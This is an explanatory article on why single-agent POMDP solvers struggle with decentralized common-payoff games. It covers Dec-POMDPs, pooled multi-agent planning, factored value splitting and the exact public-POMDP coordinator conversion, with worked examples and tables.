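# Why single-agent POMDP solvers fail on multi-agent common-payoff games

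## What is a common-payoff game, and what does a POMDP solver compute?

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward, so the players, or agents, have no conflict of interest. Coordinating is still difficult because each agent acts on its own observations and usually cannot share them with the others. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots clearing rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin needs both, and neither robot knows the other's battery level or what the other has observed.

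A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the single-agent counterpart of a common-payoff game, in which one agent acts over several steps while seeing only noisy or partial signals of the state of the world. Researchers have worked on POMDP algorithms since the 1970s, and a common-payoff game can be rewritten exactly as a POMDP, but running a solver on the result works only for very small games. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart et al., 2021) attributes this to the number of actions available at each decision in the rewritten problem, which is too large for standard solvers to handle. The number of actions matters so much because of what a solver computes at each step.

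### The formal model of the game

Control theorists, economists and AI researchers have studied these games under different names. The standard formal model today is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, obtained it by extending the POMDP to several agents with separate observations; with one agent it turns back into a POMDP. In Oliehoek and Amato's version it has these parts:

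- a set of $n$ agents;
- a finite set $S$ of states, with a distribution $b_0$ over the initial state;
- a set $A_i$ of actions for each agent $i$, where one action per agent, taken at the same step, makes a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- a set $O_i$ of observations for each agent, where one observation per agent makes a joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
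- an observation function $P(o \mid a, s')$;
- one reward function $R(s, a)$ for the whole team;
- a horizon $h$, the number of steps for which the agents act.

The agents aim to maximise the expected sum of rewards over the $h$ steps. Transitions, observations and rewards depend on the joint action, but agent $i$ sees only its own action $a_i$ and observation $o_i$. It does not see the reward, because a reward could reveal something about the state that the observations leave out.

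The definition has hardly changed since. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) still has a single joint reward function and a horizon, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) still stipulates that the agents cannot explicitly share information. They can, however, signal through the environment. If one agent can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, the model already contains a channel between them, and writing on the board is an action like any other.

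An agent's local state is everything it privately knows when it acts. In a Dec-POMDP, this is the record of its own past actions and observations. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) writes it as $(o_0^i, a_0^i, \dots, a_{t-1}^i, o_t^i)$, with an observation before the first action; other authors start with the action. A policy for agent $i$ assigns an action to each of its local states, and a joint policy consists of one policy per agent. A joint policy therefore cannot be an arbitrary rule from everybody's observations to joint actions, since agent 1 must take the same action in a given local state whatever agent 2 has seen. Randomizing does not help the team overcome this restriction because, as Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, some deterministic joint policy is always optimal.

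Some observations are public, meaning that all agents receive them and know that all receive them. Examples are a card laid face up or a sentence spoken aloud to the group. The plain Dec-POMDP does not mark which observations are public. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) added this distinction by splitting each agent's observation into a private part and a public part.

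They distinguish public information from the broader idea of common knowledge, which is whatever everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. In their example, a traveller knows that a friend would gladly come to the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would welcome it, but unless the two have talked, the traveller should probably take a taxi. Working out what is common knowledge can take a lot of computation, whereas a game's description normally specifies which signals are public. Removing the "public" label from a signal changes no agent's choices or rewards. But an imagined coordinator planning for the whole team may use only public observations, so it is worth keeping track of them.

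### Planning together, acting apart

A single designer who knows the whole model chooses all the agents' policies together before play begins. During play, each agent follows its own policy using only its own local state. Amato traces this arrangement to the team theory of Marschak and Radner in the 1950s and 1960s.

The designer supplies all the agents, so no agent has to guess how its teammates behave. Agents do have to guess in ad hoc coordination, where somebody else supplies some of the teammates, and Sokota and colleagues set that aside as a different problem. The agents here may follow any convention, however arbitrary, because the designer can build it into every policy in advance. However, the designer cannot pass along information that turns up during play.

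A small made-up game shows how much a convention can help and what its limits are. Two agents each see a private bit. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent must name the other's bit, and the team gets 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. As a Dec-POMDP, this game has four equally likely states (the pairs of bits), two actions per agent, and a single decision, which each agent makes after seeing its own bit.

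If both agents always say a fixed word, each is right half the time, independently of the other, so the team wins with probability 1/4. If each agent instead says its own bit, both are right when the bits match and both are wrong when they differ, so the team wins with probability 1/2. Each agent is still right only half the time, but the convention makes them right or wrong together.

No joint policy does better than 1/2. Agent 1's bit carries no information about agent 2's bit, so agent 1 is right exactly half the time whatever it does, and the team cannot win more often than agent 1 is right. If both agents saw both bits, each would know the answer and the team would win every time. The value is therefore 1/4 for fixed actions, 1/2 for the best joint policy, and 1 with shared observations. Better planning cannot close the gap between 1/2 and 1, because it comes entirely from the observations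 being private.

### One agent and a hidden state

A POMDP also has states, actions, observations, transitions and rewards, but only one agent. That agent needs a memory, as an example repeated in Spaan (2012), *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows. Two states look identical, and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and earns $r$, while the other leaves it in place with a reward of $-r$. The action that earns $r$ is different in each state. An agent that reacts only to its latest observation can repeat one action forever, which earns $r$ at most once, or choose at random and average zero. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, and after at most one bad step it earns $r$ every time.

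Remembering everything would work, but the record grows with every step. The agent can keep a belief instead: a probability $b(s)$ for each state $s$, given what it has done and seen. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum applies the transition function to the old belief. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

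In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) work through an example with a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with belief (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). Suppose it moves east and does not see the goal. Cell 1 now has weight 1/3 × 0.1 from a failed move out of each of cells 1 and 2, about 0.067 in all. Cells 2 and 4 have weight 0.3 each. Rescaling gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent is now fairly sure it is in cell 4.

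Åström proved in 1965 that a single agent's belief is a sufficient statistic for its history. Once the agent has the correct belief, further details of its past would not change the probability of any state, so they could not help it get more reward. A solver can therefore discard histories and treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary, fully observed decision problem.

*Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) stresses that with one decision maker, the update depends on the action taken and not on the entire decision rule. A lone agent can apply this update because it always knows which action it took, but each agent in a team knows only its own action.

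### Bellman's equation, alpha vectors and backups

Let $V^*(b)$ be the most reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ onward. Write $b^{a,o}$ for the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor, which is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The optimal value satisfies Bellman's equation:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b^{a,o}) \Big].$$

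For each action, the bracket holds the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. One evaluation of the right-hand side is a backup. With a finite horizon, a solver starts at the last step, where nothing follows, and backs up one step at a time to the first. (In that case the $V$ on the right is the value with one step fewer to go.)

There are infinitely many beliefs, so the solver cannot do this one belief at a time. What rescues it is the shape of the value function. Fix a plan, meaning an action now and a choice of what to do after each observation, down to the end. From each state $s$ this plan has some expected reward $\alpha(s)$. From a belief, its expected reward is the average $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. The list of numbers $\alpha(s)$, one per state, is an alpha vector. The agent is free to choose the best plan for its belief, so the optimal value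 is a maximum of linear functions:

$$V(b) = \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} \sum_{s} b(s)\,\alpha(s),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of vectors the solver keeps. Smallwood and Sondik proved in 1973 that for a finite horizon a finite set suffices. Over an infinite horizon the optimal value function may need infinitely many, but a finite set comes as close as one likes. The function is convex, which for two states means that it sags in the middle and rises towards the ends. Spaan's explanation is that an agent who is sure of the state can predict better, and so choose better, than one who is not.

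A backup on vectors builds new plans out of old ones. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out the recipe. Choose an action $a$, and for each observation $o$ choose an old vector $\alpha_o$ to follow if $o$ arrives. The new vector is

$$\alpha'(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',\,o} P(s' \mid s,a)\, P(o \mid a,s')\, \alpha_{o}(s').$$

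In a simple example, a single agent must name a hidden bit and has three actions. "Say 0" and "say 1" end the game and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. "Look" gives a reward of −0.1 and returns a reading that is right 80% of the time. There is no discounting. With one step left, saying 0 has the value vector (1, 0), which means a reward of 1 if the bit is 0 and 0 if the bit is 1. Saying 1 has the vector (0, 1). Looking has the vector (−0.1, −0.1), which the solver discards because it is worse than both of the others at every belief.

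With two steps left, looking becomes useful. The plan "look, then say whatever the reading shows" is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 whether the bit is 0 or 1, so its vector is (0.7, 0.7). Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the bit is 1. None of the three other plans that begin with a look, such as looking and then saying 0 regardless, is best for any value of $p$. The value with two steps left is therefore the largest of $1-p$, $p$ and 0.7. The agent should look when $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 and otherwise answer at once.

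A POMDP solver of this kind therefore returns a set of vectors, each with an action attached. During play, the agent updates its belief, finds the vector with the highest value at that belief, and takes the attached action. Other solvers store the answer differently or approximate it, but they still maximize over actions in some form.

To compute that maximum, a full backup considers $|A|\,|\Gamma|^{|O|}$ candidate vectors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|\Gamma|$ the number of old vectors and $|O|$ the number of observations. Pruning then uses a linear program to test each candidate and removes those that are not the best at any belief. The example had 3 × 2² = 12 candidates, several of them identical because the game had already ended. The factor $|A|$ is not a concern when there are only three actions.

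### Why each agent cannot run this on its own

It is tempting to give each member of a team its own POMDP solver. The bit-naming game is enough to show what goes wrong. Each agent has four deterministic rules, and the team's probability of winning depends on the pair:

| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2 says its own bit | Agent 2 says the opposite | Agent 2 always says 0 | Agent 2 always says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
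| Say your own bit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always say 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always say 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose agent 1 has seen a 0, believes the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and tries to do a backup. If the partner says its own bit, the team wins whenever that bit is 0, so the value of saying 0 is 1/2. If the partner says the opposite of its bit, the value is 0, because whenever agent 1's "0" is correct, the partner says "1" and gets it wrong. Agent 1's belief and action are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the single value that a backup requires. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) states the general fact that only a joint policy has a meaningful value, not a single agent's policy in isolation.

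In longer games, agent 1 also cannot update its belief as it would in a POMDP. Bayes' rule needs $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the joint action $a$, and agent 1 does not know what agent 2 did. It could average over agent 2's possible actions, but the weights depend on agent 2's policy, which the designer has yet to choose. Oliehoek and Amato report that no known statistic compresses an agent's private history the way a belief does without giving up optimality. In some games a planner can safely merge certain histories, but this does not replace them all with a belief.

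One workaround is to hold the partner's policy fixed. The partner then becomes part of the environment, and agent 1 faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes what the partner has observed. A POMDP solver can find agent 1's best response. Then agent 1 stays fixed while agent 2 improves, and they alternate until neither can gain by changing. This method, called alternating maximization, converges, but it can converge to a poor pair of policies. In the table, if agent 2 starts with "always say 0", every rule for agent 1 scores 1/4, so agent 1 loses nothing by picking a fixed word too. Agent 2 then can't gain by changing, and the search stops at half the best value the team could achieve.

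The loss can be much worse than that. In Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, two agents face two doors, with treasure behind one and a tiger equally likely to be behind either. If agent 1 opens the left door immediately, agent 2's best reply is to open it too. Their expected shared payoff for that step is then −15 (an even chance of −50 or +20), compared with −46 if agent 2 listens and −100 if it opens the other door. If both agents listened first, the payoff for the step would be −2, but neither can reach that outcome by changing only its own action. Sokota and colleagues warn that such a procedure can end arbitrarily far from the best joint policy.

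Another repair enlarges the belief to cover the partner's future policy as well as the state. Oliehoek and Amato call this a multiagent belief, and it is enough for one agent to work out its best reply. But someone has to specify the probabilities of the partner's policies before planning, and those policies are what the planning is meant to find. In the bit-naming game, if an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to use any of the four rules, each of its own rules is worth exactly 1/4. It then has no reason to prefer "say your own bit", even though the agents would win half the time if both used that rule.

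## Why is it not enough to let one planner choose joint actions?

An agent cannot plan well alone because it doesn't know what its partners see or how they will act. A single planner avoids this problem if, after every step, all the agents report their observations to it instantly and without errors, and it tells each agent what to do next. The planner then knows every action and observation so far, so it can keep a single belief over the states and update it by Bayes' rule, with the joint action and joint observation in place of $a$ and $o$.

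This model, the multi-agent POMDP (MPOMDP), has the same states, actions, observations and rewards as the Dec-POMDP and differs only in what each agent knows. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) notes that it becomes an ordinary POMDP if one ignores that each action and observation has a separate part for each agent. Any POMDP solver can then run on it in principle, but the number of joint actions soon becomes too large for the solver to handle, and a team that cannot communicate cannot follow the resulting policy.

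### How fast the numbers grow

$N$ agents with $a$ actions each have $a^N$ joint actions, since the agents can choose any combination of actions. With 5 actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions, five have 3,125, and ten have 9,765,625. The number of joint observations grows in the same way, so ten agents with 2 observations each have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

The tables that define the game grow too. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* puts them at $s^2 a^N$ entries for transitions, $s\,a^N$ for rewards and $s\,o^N$ for observations, where $s$ is the number of states and $o$ the number of observations per agent. The last figure is for sensors that respond to the state alone. If observations also depend on the joint action, as in the standard Dec-POMDP, the count is $s\,a^N o^N$. Ten agents with 5 actions and 2 observations each, in a world of just 100 states, need tables of these sizes:

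| Table | Entries |
|---|---|
| Transitions | 97,656,250,000 |
| Rewards | 976,562,500 |
| Observations, if they depend on the state alone | 102,400 |
| Observations, if they also depend on the joint action | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The number of states often grows with the team too. In *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, Amato and Oliehoek (2014) tested planners on a line of firefighters with burning houses beside and between them. With four agents the problem had 243 states, 81 joint actions and 16 joint observations. With ten agents it had 177,147 states, 59,049 joint actions and 1,024 joint observations.

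A planner can avoid writing out the tables if it has a simulator, a program that takes a state and a joint action and samples what happens next. But it still has to choose among the joint actions. An exact backup is infeasible at this size because it has $|A|\,|\Gamma|^{|O|}$ candidate vectors. With only two old vectors and 1,024 joint observations, the factor $|\Gamma|^{|O|}$ already has 309 digits.

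### A policy the team cannot carry out

An optimal MPOMDP policy assigns a joint action to each pooled belief, so every agent needs to know every observation before it acts. A fast enough computer would handle the size of the problem, but it would not give the agents this information. In the bit-naming game, the pooled planner has access to both bits and computes a value of 1, but the actual team can get at most 1/2.

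*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) includes a small abstract game that shows where such a plan fails. After a first joint action, each of two agents sees either A or B, with all four combinations equally likely, and must choose action 1 or action 2. The table compares the pooled planner's choices with the best pair of separate rules.

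| Agents 1 and 2 see | Pooled planner's joint action | Payoff | Joint action under separate rules | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2, 2 | 2.0 |
| A, B | 1, 2 | 4.0 | 2, 2 | 3.6 |
| B, A | 1, 2 | 4.4 | 1, 2 | 4.4 |
| B, B | 2, 1 | 2.0 | 1, 2 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 3.1 | | 2.75 |

When agent 1 sees A, the pooled planner assigns it action 2 if its partner also saw A, and action 1 if its partner saw B. Agent 1 cannot tell these cases apart, so it must choose one action for both. Agent 2 has the same problem, which is why the average falls from 3.1 to 2.75.

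An inflated value is harmful mainly when it leads the planner to rank the options incorrectly, which can happen. As Oliehoek and colleagues explain, a pooled planner assigns no value to telling the agents about each other's observations, since its model assumes they already know these. Suppose that in the bit-naming game each agent can first show its bit to the other, which reduces the team's reward by 0.1. If both do so, each knows the answer and the team earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If neither does, the team earns 1/2 at best. If only one does, the team earns even less, because the agent that showed its bit still has to guess. The pooled planner values showing neither bit at 1 and showing both at 0.8, so it never has the agents show their bits, and the team misses the better plan.

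One planner is enough if the agents have a free, instant and lossless channel. Amato, Chowdhary and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the team is then equivalent to a centralized planner, and the worst-case complexity drops accordingly. But the policy depends on that channel staying up. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* lists vulnerability to communication failures among the MPOMDP's weaknesses. Its model covers intermittent links, such as those disrupted by jamming, and includes the MPOMDP as the special case in which the links always work.

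### What the pooled value is good for

The centre could carry out any joint policy that the separate agents could, by ignoring the extra information. The MPOMDP value is therefore an upper bound on the value of the original game, which makes it useful in a search.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove a whole chain of such bounds:

$$Q^* \le Q_{\mathrm{BG}} \le Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}} \le Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}.$$

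Each $Q$ is the value of taking a joint action now and then continuing optimally, under a different assumption about what the agents will know. $Q^*$ applies to the real team and $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ to the MPOMDP. $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ lies between them and assumes the agents learn each other's observations one step late. $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ is the most optimistic because it assumes the planner sees the true state.

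They used these bounds in a search that builds a joint policy one step at a time. For each partial policy, the search adds the reward expected from the steps already fixed to an upper bound on the rest. If the total is no better than a complete policy already in hand, the search can discard the partial policy and everything that would grow out of it. On Dec-Tiger with a horizon of four steps, the choice of bound made a large difference:

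| Bound | Partial policies | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$ | 37,536,938,118 | 431,776 |
| $Q_{\mathrm{POMDP}}$ | 559,653,390 | 5,961 |
| $Q_{\mathrm{BG}}$ | 301,333,698 | 3,208 |

The MPOMDP bound took 0.13 seconds to compute and cut the search from five days to under two hours. On a horizon-five problem in which two nodes share a broadcast channel, the search took 5.3 seconds with the MPOMDP bound and was still unfinished after five days with $Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}$. These problems are tiny, though, with two agents and a handful of steps.

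### Splitting the value over small groups

For larger teams that can communicate, researchers have mostly turned to tree search during play. A standard method is partially observable Monte Carlo planning, or POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. It draws a state from the current belief, simulates a run of actions and observations, and stores the results in a tree whose branches are possible histories. At each history $h$ it tries the action with the highest

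$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_h+1)}{n_a}},$$

where $Q(h,a)$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ in earlier simulations, $N_h$ counts visits to $h$, $n_a$ counts how often the search tried $a$ there, and $c$ is a constant. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. When the real observation arrives, the simulated states on the matching branch serve as the new belief.

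Large teams cause two problems for a single planner. The search has to try every joint action at least a few times at each history, and the ten firefighters have 59,049 joint actions. Some simulations must also have produced the joint observation that actually occurs. If none did, the planner has no belief left and may have to fall back on something as crude as random actions.

Amato and Oliehoek eased both problems by splitting the value over small, overlapping groups of agents:

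$$Q(a) \approx \sum_{e} Q_e(a_e),$$

where $e$ runs over the groups and $a_e$ is the part of the joint action that belongs to group $e$. A coordination graph shows which agents share a group. For the ten firefighters, the groups are the nine pairs of neighbours. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of actions, so the planner stores 81 values at a history instead of 59,049.

Most firefighters belong to two pairs and must do the same thing in both, so the planner cannot pick the best actions for each pair separately. Instead, it can start at one end of the line. For each action of the second agent, it records the first agent's best reply and the value of that reply. It adds this value to the values of the next pair, drops the first agent, and repeats the process down the line. This procedure, called variable elimination, finds the joint action with the highest sum without listing all the joint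 actions. It works well when the graph is sparse, but in a dense graph the planner has to consider many agents at once, and the amount of computation becomes exponential again.

The simulator returns only the team's total reward, not how much of it each pair earned. The method therefore records, for each pair's actions, the average total reward in the simulations that included them. One version ("factored statistics") keeps a single tree of joint histories and splits only the action values. Another ("factored trees") builds a separate tree for each pair, which follows only that pair's actions and observations.

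In the four-agent firefighting problem, plain POMCP did poorly with few simulations but performed best once it had enough. Factored trees found good policies very quickly and then stopped improving, while factored statistics eventually came close to POMCP. With ten agents, POMCP was only slightly better than acting at random, and both factored methods did much better.

Galesloot and colleagues took this much further by also improving the belief. They weight each simulated state by how likely it makes the real joint observation, instead of discarding states that do not match it. In the tree-per-group version, each pair has its own set of weighted states and updates them using only its own two observations. This requires the agents' observations to be independent given the new state and joint action. Even then, no pair's belief reflects everything the team has seen.

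Their planners handled 64 firefighters, where earlier experiments had stopped at 10. With two actions each, 64 firefighters have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ joint actions, and the planners had at most five seconds per step. On RockSample, in which robots collect rock samples on a grid, they went from 2 agents to 6. Planners that did not split the value did better with small teams but could not run beyond 20 firefighters or 5 robots. Because the robots move, no fixed graph describes who must coordinate with whom. The experiments used graphs that linked the robots in a line or in pairs, and even this arbitrary choice helped when there were many agents.

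*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the same idea. It splits values over regions and finds a joint action by Max-Sum, in which agents and regions exchange messages. A region's message to an agent gives the best payoff the region can still reach for each of that agent's actions. An agent's message to a region adds up what each of the agent's actions is worth in its other regions. With three or more agents, the graph of all pairs contains loops, so the method damps the messages to help them converge. *NonZero* (2026), a tree search for teams, by contrast argues that sums of local values miss complex interactions, and that random or rule-of-thumb sampling of joint actions often misses the few good ones.

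### When splitting misleads

Splitting works best when the team's value is close to a sum of local values. Amato and Oliehoek proved that their method finds the best joint action in the limit if the value is such a sum plus random noise, the groups do not overlap, and the search samples each group's actions independently of the others'. For overlapping groups, they bounded the error, assuming that a shared agent's action has little effect on the neighbouring group. Neither result covers the full tree search, because its rule for picking actions does not guarantee independent sampling. Factored trees may not converge, because the reward that follows a group's local history also depends on what the agents outside the group have seen and done.

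Redundancy is a simple case in which splitting gives the wrong answer. Three pumps are broken, and any one of them could keep a plant running. Each pump has its own agent that can repair it. Each repair reduces the team's payoff by 1, and repairing none reduces it by 10, so exactly one agent should repair its pump.

Suppose the planner splits the value over the three pairs of agents and samples all joint actions equally often. If neither agent in a pair repairs, the team's average reward is −5.5, because the team loses 1 if the third agent repairs and 10 if it doesn't. If one agent in the pair repairs, the average is −1.5, and if both do, it is −2.5. Adding up the three pairs gives −8.5 for one repair, −5.5 for two and −7.5 for three. The planner therefore orders two repairs, and the team loses 2 when one repair would have lost only 1. Putting all three agents into one group would fix this,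 but it would also eliminate the saving from splitting the value.

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, for two failed components and a value function split into one term per agent. If failure costs far more than repairs, acting on the split value means repairing both components, whether the system needs both or only one.

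### Measuring the price of separate decisions

The same study measured how much a team loses when its members choose their actions separately. Bhustali and colleagues modelled a system of four components that works as long as at least $k$ of them do. Each component is intact, badly damaged or failed. It has its own agent, which can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. Inspections give noisy readings, and repairs cost between 30 and 90. The team also incurs a penalty for the risk that the whole system fails.

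This gives 81 states, 81 joint actions and 81 joint observations, the largest version that SARSOP, a point-based POMDP solver, could handle. The study used SARSOP to compute a near-optimal policy for a planner with all the information, then compared that policy with seven learning algorithms that choose each agent's action separately. The losses below are averages over the best of ten training runs for each algorithm.

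| Components that must work | Cost of the reference policy | Lowest cost with separate choices | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 747.54 | 746.64 | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 303.93 | 309.16 | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 138.59 | 144.31 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 50.41 | 53.58 | 10.3% |

(In the first row, the difference between the two costs is within sampling error.)

When the system needs all four components, each agent should maintain its own component regardless of what the others do. When the system needs only one, whether a repair is worth its cost depends on the condition of the other components. In that case, the reference policy maintained components 1 and 2 and let the others fail. The best of the separate policies did the same by having both agents repair every five steps, at different times. It cost 6.3% more than the reference policy, while a maintenance schedule with optimized inspection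 intervals and repair thresholds cost 39% more.

Much of the 10.3% loss seems to come from the difficulty of learning to coordinate, not from private information. One of the seven algorithms gave every agent all the information but still chose each action independently, and it lost 6.8%. Two others used the same information to choose a joint action directly and came within 1% of the reference. The reference itself may not be optimal, however. SARSOP's approximate lower bound on the cost was 43.67, so the best pooled policy could cost less than the reference's 50.41, which would make the true loss larger. Bhustali and colleagues could not repeat the measurement on larger systems because computing the reference runs into the same exponential growth in joint actions and observations.

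## How can a team be turned into one agent exactly, and how many actions does that agent have?

The pooled planner's policy fails in practice because it depends on observations that the agents do not share. A planner could use only public observations, but if it chose joint actions, the agents could not use their private observations. In the bit-naming game, where nothing is public, such a planner could only tell each agent to say a fixed word, and the team would win 1/4 of the time. The planner does better by choosing a rule for each agent, such as "say your own bit", which the agent applies to what it has seen.

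Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why any exact method of this kind has to choose rules. If a single Bellman-style recursion is to find the best policies for all the agents, it has to run on information they all have, because each agent must be able to look up its part of the answer during play. But if each agent's action depended only on that shared information, its private observations would go unused. Each step of the recursion must therefore produce a rule for every agent, which is a function from its private information to its action.

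### Building the public POMDP

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turned this idea into an exact conversion. They imagine a coordinator who sees every public observation and nothing else. At each step, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each of the agent's possible local states. The prescriptions for all the agents together form a joint prescription. Each agent looks up its own local state in its prescription and takes the action listed there, so the agents have nothing left to decide.

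Sokota and colleagues call the coordinator's problem the public POMDP. They build it from the original game as follows:

- A state is a history $h$, a record of everything that has happened in the game so far.
- An action is a joint prescription $\Gamma = (\Gamma_1, \dots, \Gamma_N)$, where $N$ is the number of agents.
- If the history is $h$, agent $i$ is in local state $s_i(h)$, so the agents take the joint action $\Gamma(h) = (\Gamma_1(s_1(h)), \dots, \Gamma_N(s_N(h)))$. The game's own rules then determine the next history and the reward.
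- An observation is whatever the game makes public at that step.

The states have to be histories because the actions a prescription leads to depend on what each agent has seen, which the original game's state does not show. Nayyar and colleagues instead use a state made up of the game's current state and each agent's current observation and private memory. This serves the same purpose and takes less space when agents keep only part of their past.

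The coordinator does not see the history, so it keeps a belief $b(h)$ over the possible ones. Every longer history $h'$ extends exactly one shorter history $h$. After joint prescription $\Gamma$ and public observation $o$, Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$b'(h') = \frac{b(h)\, P(h' \mid h, \Gamma(h))}{P(o \mid b, \Gamma)}$$

for each $h'$ that agrees with $o$, and zero for the rest. Bellman's equation becomes

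$$V^*(b) = \max_{\Gamma} \Big[ \sum_{h} b(h)\, R(h, \Gamma(h)) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, \Gamma)\, V^*(b^{\Gamma,o}) \Big].$$

This equation has the same form as the single-agent equation, except that the maximum is over joint prescriptions instead of actions.

In the bit-naming game, the coordinator starts with four equally likely histories, one for each pair of bits. Each agent's four prescriptions are the rules in the earlier table, and the table's 16 cells are the joint prescriptions. The coordinator picks the best cell, which gives the team's true value of 1/2 rather than the pooled planner's 1.

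### Why the value stays the same

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the conversion never changes the best achievable value. Their proof turns any joint policy into a policy for the coordinator and back.

A joint policy specifies what every agent would do in each of its local states after each public history, and the coordinator can issue exactly those rules as prescriptions. Conversely, given a policy for the coordinator, each agent can work out which prescription the coordinator would issue after the current public history and follow it.

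The two versions earn the same reward when all chance events, meaning the initial state and the noise in every transition and observation, are fixed in advance. The agents then begin with the same observations in both versions, so they take the same first actions and reach the same next state. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Because the rewards match for every possible set of chance events, their averages match too. Every policy in one version has a counterpart in the other, so the best policies earn the same average reward.

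The team can play without an actual coordinator if each agent carries an identical copy of one, as Sokota and colleagues describe. At every step, each copy computes the full joint prescription from its belief, and each agent applies its own part. All the copies then update on the same public observation. The agents don't have to transmit anything, provided that the copies break ties in the same way.

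An agent must also keep its private information out of its copy. In the bit-naming game, agent 1 knows its own bit, but its copy must still treat that bit as unknown. Otherwise, the copy would start to issue different prescriptions from agent 2's copy.

The copies do not need to store old prescriptions, because they can recompute them from the public record. The coordinator's policy gives the first prescription, the record and the first prescription together give the second, and so on. This works only if nothing is removed from the record. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the belief update would no longer hold if the agents forgot some of what they had shared.

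### What a public signal means

Suppose the bit-naming game gains an opening round in which both agents say 0 or 1 aloud, at no cost, before they name each other's bits. The coordinator's first action is again one of 16 joint prescriptions, this time for the announcements. If agent 1 then announces "0", what the coordinator should conclude depends on the prescription that agent 1 was following:

| Agent 1's prescription | Probability that its bit is 1 after it announces "0" |
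|---|---|
| Say your own bit | 0 |
| Say the opposite | 1 |
| Always say 0 | 1/2 |

The announcement is the same in all three cases. A lone agent in a POMDP needs to know only its own action to update its belief, but here the action "0" is not enough without the rule that produced it. The coordinator's own action is that rule, so it can still use the ordinary POMDP update.

Four of the 16 joint prescriptions for the opening round reveal both bits, since each agent can announce either its own bit or the opposite. After any of these, the coordinator can tell each agent what to answer, and the team wins every time. The other 12 leave at least one bit hidden, and the team wins at most half the time. Allowing announcements without penalty therefore raises the value of the game from 1/2 to 1.

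The announcements help only if the agents interpret them the same way. If agent 1 announces its own bit while agent 2's copy of the coordinator has agent 1 announcing the opposite bit, agent 2 will name the wrong bit every time.

Silence can also be informative, depending on the prescription. In an example from Mahajan and Mannan, two devices share a communication channel, and a transmission fails if both send at once. Each device can hold one packet, and each finds out afterwards whether the other transmitted. Suppose a device has a packet with probability 0.5, a new one arrives with probability 0.2, and the device stays silent. If its prescription was to transmit any packet it had, it must have had none, so the probability that it has one at the next step is 0.2. If its prescription was to wait, the silence carries no information and the probability rises to 0.6.

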